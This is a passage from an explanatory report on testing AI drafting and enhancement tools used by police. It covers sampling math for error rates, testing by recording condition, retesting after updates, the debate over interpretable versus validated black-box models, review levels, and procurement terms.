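### No errors in 300 statements

Suppose a police force wants to know whether at most 1 per cent of a drafting program's statements are unsupported. The force generates drafts from 300 different recordings and picks one statement at random from each draft. Reviewers with no ties to the vendor compare each statement with its recording and find that all 300 are supported.

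If 1 per cent of a system's statements were unsupported, the chance of finding none in a check of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent, and it would be lower at any higher rate. A check of 300 that finds none therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most about 1 per cent. When a check finds no unsupported statements, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number checked.

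If one of the 300 statements is unsupported, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent and the program fails. The force would have to check 473 statements to support the 1 per cent limit with one error, or 628 with two. Before anyone sees a result, the force should decide how many statements to check and how many errors to allow.

The zero-error version often fails good software. A program with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 22 per cent of the time, so a vendor could reasonably ask for a larger test that tolerates a few errors. But if a vendor submitted ten versions that each had a true error rate of 1 per cent, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passed, so the force should insist on seeing every result.

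Taking one statement from each recording matters because errors cluster within recordings. If the 300 statements came from 15 drafts, one noisy recording could make 20 of them wrong. In the extreme case, where a recording makes either all of its statements wrong or none, the test amounts to 15 independent checks, and finding no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of only about 18 per cent.

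Reviewers make mistakes too. The automated judge that Mustafa and Husain used might miss almost one unsupported event in five. If it did, finding no errors in 300 checks would support an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent on the error rate. That limit doesn't account for blind spots the judge might share with the drafting program.

If 1 per cent of statements are unsupported and errors are independent, a draft with 20 statements has about an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one. A police force that wants at most 1 per cent of drafts to contain any unsupported statement has to check 300 whole drafts, or 6,000 statements, and find none. It should put officers' own reports through the same test for a fair comparison, since people also write things that the recording does not support.

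### Testing for what is missing

A program can lower its rate of unsupported statements by writing less. Mustafa and Husain therefore read that rate alongside event F1, which falls when a system misses events. They also chose not to combine their measures into one score, because a good transcription score could then hide invented events. Buyers should not accept a single combined score, for the same reason.

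Vendors may have motives to leave things out of reports. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a company that sells police both equipment and drafting software has an interest in how reports describe the equipment. Axon, for example, makes both Tasers and Draft One. Stanley does not show that any company has acted on this interest. Reviewers could test for such omissions using recordings in which an officer fires a Taser. They would count how many drafts mention the firing and any misfire, then compare the results with those for another maker's equipment. Checking only for unsupported statements would not detect a draft that left out a misfire.

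### Quiet recordings and struggles

Passing an accuracy test shows only that software is accurate enough on recordings like those in the test. Suppose 95 per cent of a department's recordings are calm conversations, on which the software gets 0.2 per cent of statements wrong, and 5 per cent are struggles, on which it gets 15 per cent wrong. The average is 0.94 per cent, so the software meets a 1 per cent limit despite its high error rate on struggles, which are the recordings most likely to lead to a charge of assaulting an officer.

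The 300-statement test might not reveal this. If only ten of the statements came from struggles and all ten were supported, the result would be consistent with an error rate of up to 26 per cent in struggles. The force needs a separate result for each condition that matters, such as shouting, crowds, traffic, radio chatter and several people speaking at once. All four pipelines in the 27-recording study did worst on shouting and crowd noise, so it makes sense to test those first. Three hundred recorded struggles may be hard to find, but sixty without an error would support a limit of about 5 per cent. The force could then publish that weaker guarantee for struggles or switch drafting off for them.

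Recordings differ in how people speak as well as in their background. Mustafa and Husain cite a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues that found racial disparities in speech recognition, but they did not label race or ethnicity in their own recordings. As they say, the lack of a reported disparity in their results is therefore not evidence that there was none. A department should collect test recordings from the neighbourhoods it polices, including speakers of the local dialects and second-language speakers.

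A system's score can depend heavily on the material used to test it. Mustafa and Husain built a program that compares a photograph of a knife with a catalogue and ranks the likely matches. On a scale where 100 means that every correct match is ranked at the top, it scored 85.7 on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4 on harder ones, many of them from real investigations. A detective would usually need the score for the harder photographs, even if a vendor advertised the higher one.

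### After an update

Test results apply only to the version of a system that was tested. Kulkarni and colleagues designed Axon's drafting system to work with various speech recognisers and language models, so that the company can switch to whichever performs best. After a switch, the 300 checked statements come from software that the department no longer uses. A model that is better on average may still be worse at one thing. A more fluent model might write a plausible sentence where the old one left a gap for the officer. Changing the vendor's standing instructions to the model, or the microphone in the camera, can have similar effects.

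Repeating the whole test for every update would be expensive. It would be cheaper to keep the test recordings, run the new version on them and have people check only the statements that changed, while the old version stays in use. The force should keep the recordings secret from the vendor and replace some of them each time. Otherwise, developers could tune the software to the test, deliberately or not. According to Resch, the Federal Judicial Center's 2023 guide for judges says AI systems should be "tested and validated continuously".

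### The case for glass boxes

Testing of this kind evaluates a system by its results and treats the model as a black box, whose workings nobody can usefully follow. In *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024), Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, object to that approach where a person's liberty is at stake. They want a presumption in favour of "glass box" AI, whose decisions a person can trace step by step, and would require the government to justify any exception.

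An interpretable model has visible steps, while an "explainable" one is a black box with an account added afterwards. Only an interpretable model shows how it reached a particular decision. If Ames asked a language model why it wrote "punched", she would get more fluent text, with no assurance that it described what the model had done.

Garrett and Rudin also reject the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. Criminal justice records are full of errors and gaps, and simple models can do as well or better on them while letting people spot a bad entry. For example, a New Mexico score for the risk of new criminal activity adds two points if the person is 22 or younger and three for a pending charge, up to a total of 13. A defendant whose pending charge was a clerical error can see the three points and challenge them.

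*Scientific Models and Computer Tiers* (DeVito and Jurs, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for expert evidence. Courts would admit results from transparent machines, such as those that identify chemicals, without a new barrier. They would admit results from proprietary software, such as programs that analyse mixed DNA samples, only if the defence could examine the code, with an expert's help where needed. They would exclude results from inherently opaque systems, including many neural networks. That last group covers the models used for AI enhancement, modern speech recognition and drafting.

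*Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (2025) objects to opaque systems on moral grounds, calling such a system "an accuser the defendant cannot face".

### The case for tested black boxes

Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), who build forensic software, take the opposite view in *The opacity myth*. They say that developers do understand how the software works, and that the truly opaque instrument is an examiner who relies on training and experience. They argue that jurors need to know whether someone validated the system under conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether it worked well enough under those conditions. They point out that neither *Daubert* nor the English rules on expert evidence require jurors to understand the method for the evidence to be admitted.

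The researchers who defend validated systems have built their own, which are favourable examples. These systems compare voices or fired cartridge cases using statistical models, and other researchers can inspect the data and software. A commercial drafting product whose vendor withholds its instructions, training data and past versions is much less open, so the defence of validated systems does not automatically extend to it.

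Garrett and Rudin describe DNA software that New York City's medical examiner stopped using after a federal judge ordered its code disclosed and concerns about its accuracy emerged. A state judge later noted that, for samples from four or more people, estimates of the chance of an incorrect conclusion exceeded 50 per cent. Disclosure helped, but a test that reported results separately for each number of contributors could have found that weakness without the code, if someone independent had run it.

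For audio and video, the choice is narrower than Garrett and Rudin suggest. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) notes that simple interpretable models struggle with unstructured data, where black boxes do better. Garrett and Rudin cite neural networks that show how they classified a picture, for instance by pointing to the part of a bird's wing that matched a training photograph. But sorting pictures into known categories is far easier than transcribing what two people shouted during a fight.

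Anyone can check a transcript by playing the recording and hearing whether the speaker said "not", whereas a judge cannot check a risk score's prediction that a defendant will offend next year. A black-box model is therefore acceptable for transcription if people can compare every line that matters with the sound. If the sound is too poor for that, an interpretable model would not help much, because its steps would only show that the words were guesses based on data from other people's arrests. The output of either model should then be kept out of evidence.

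In *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (Duke Law, 2026), Garrett describes the choice as one between well-tested interpretable systems and black boxes of "uncertain reliability". This leaves out well-tested black boxes, which Morrison and colleagues defend. But he is right about current practice. DeVito and Jurs found that courts have relied on developers' own validation studies when admitting DNA software, and found only one case in which a court ordered disclosure of the code. Accepting a black box because it has been validated is reasonable only if someone other than the vendor did the validation.

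### "Assistive" and "Verify"

Passing a test does not settle how much a person should check each time a system is used. Mustafa and Husain propose two levels of checking. At the "Assistive" level, a person checks the output before relying on it. At the "Verify" level, a person checks every output used against its source. They place knife identification at the Assistive level because an analyst can compare the recovered knife side by side with the suggested match and treats the match as a lead. They place all AI review of body-camera footage at the Verify level, and add that its output should not inform arrests, reviews of force, disciplinary findings or conclusions about the evidence without independent human and legal review.

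The two definitions are similar, since both require a person to check the output. In practice, an assistive tool offers suggestions that the user can accept or discard, while a "Verify" tool produces statements that enter a record. Mustafa and Husain propose the levels for governance, and nobody has tested whether people who follow them catch more errors.

It would be better to assign the levels to uses than to tools. If Lind runs an enhancer to decide which frames of the bystander's video deserve a closer look, the use is assistive, and she loses a few minutes if the enhancer adds a fist that wasn't there. If the prosecutor wants to show the same frames to Reed's lawyer during plea talks, someone has to check the fist against the original first, and if the original is too unclear to confirm it, the prosecutor should not show the frames.

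Some uses fit neither level. To verify that nothing happened in 300 hours of footage, a person would have to watch it all, so the force can only rely on a tested rate of missed events. It should state this whenever it uses the result.

### What checking costs

Full checking may use up the time that machine drafting saves. Axon's users reported saving 22 minutes, so the half-hour check of a 20-claim draft would leave an officer about eight minutes behind.

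Links from each claim to its moment in the recording would help. If each claim took 30 seconds to judge, checking 20 would take ten minutes. Playing the recording through once would take another ten, so the officer would save two minutes overall. Checking only the six claims most likely to affect the charge would save about nine minutes but leave 14 unchecked. Skipping the full playback would save more, but the officer would lose the best protection against omissions. Mustafa and Husain also warn that such links can make a wrong statement look checked, and that verification "may shift rather than remove the review burden".

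In the Manchester trial, even ordinary editing seems to have used up the time the software saved. According to Techdirt, officers spent much of their time removing irrelevant information, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts the software had missed. Lieutenant Barter of the Manchester police said it was easier for officers to type the reports themselves.

If drafting software saves a department no time once its reports are properly checked, the department should keep checking them and conclude that the software is not worth buying for arrest reports. It might still keep the software for minor reports, such as lost property, where errors are easy to correct.

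These systems may be more useful for footage that nobody watches. Mustafa and Husain cite a year-long trial in London in which 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours. Prosecutors and investigators often could not view the footage. A program that flagged possible uses of force for a supervisor could lead to more human review than happens now, even if it missed some. Each pipeline in their study took less than 39 seconds to process a minute of video. The supervisor would still have to watch each flagged moment, and a lack of flags would not clear an officer.

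Testing also costs money. At the London average of about 15 minutes per recording, one reviewer would need about 76 hours to watch 300 recordings, and testing five separate conditions would take about 380 hours. A department with 24 officers cannot do that, but a state laboratory could do it once on behalf of every department that uses the product.

### What contracts already ask for

The most detailed terms so far come from a task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a nonpartisan American policy organisation. Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) tells agencies to require independent validation of risky systems instead of relying on vendors' claims, and to reassess them at least once a year. Its procurement guide, *Appendix F* (2026), lists terms for the contract. They are guidance, and leave the numbers for each agency to fill in:

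| Term in the procurement guide | How a police force could make it testable |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability and consistency requirements | At most 1 per cent unsupported statements, with a separate result for each recording condition |
| Disclosure of known failure modes | Error rates for shouting, crowds and overlapping speech |
| Notice of changes, new validation after updates, and a right to refuse risky ones | The old version stays in use until the new one passes the same test |
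| Independent validation, for substantial-risk systems | Testers choose the recordings and publish every result |
| Audit rights for independent experts, for substantial-risk systems | Access to logs, saved first drafts and officers' notes |
| Explanations of individual cases, for complex systems | A link from each statement to its moment in the recording |

The last requirement needs the most care because Garrett and Rudin distrust explanations that a language model writes about its own draft. A link to the recording instead gives a lawyer something to check. The guide also says vendors should accept liability for system errors and indemnify agencies for civil rights violations. That would change current practice, in which the signing officer takes responsibility for the draft.

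The council's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) sorts systems by risk and by likely benefit. Anything that influences charging or pleas counts as substantial risk, so police drafting software would qualify. "Minimal, uncertain, or no improvement" counts as low opportunity, and the Manchester result on speed fits that description. A system with both ratings falls under "generally avoid", although a department that ran its own trial of a newer version might reach a better rating. The framework calls for such a trial before full use, in the agency's real working conditions and with success criteria set in advance. For complex, high-risk systems, it also calls for the agency to be able to freeze the software if problems appear.

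If a vendor refuses the essential terms, the framework advises agencies to look elsewhere or reconsider whether they need AI. A large city can do that more easily than a small town with one or two suppliers. The council identifies shared review bodies and pre-approved vendor lists as questions for future work. Stanford Law School's *AI in Criminal Justice* praises the task force's standards but says that careful vetting by police, prosecutors and judges is "not what's happening."

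Binding rules cover only parts of the specification. California requires police to keep the first draft and an audit trail, but sets no limit on errors. The US government's standards institute, NIST (2026), warned in a January reference document that generative tools can add "artificial pixel information" to pictures of faces. The document's stated purpose is to raise awareness of the risks.

Courts could demand more than buyers do, but only if someone raises the issue. The Visual Evidence Lab describes a 2023 Florida retrial in which an AI-enhanced recording played a key part in the conviction, yet neither the *Frye* nor the *Daubert* test came up. It suggests that judges use standing orders, which apply to every case in their courtrooms, to deal with parties who fail to disclose AI enhancement. Such an order could also require the party offering an enhanced clip to file the system's test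 results, so that the judge would see the error rate even if nobody objected.
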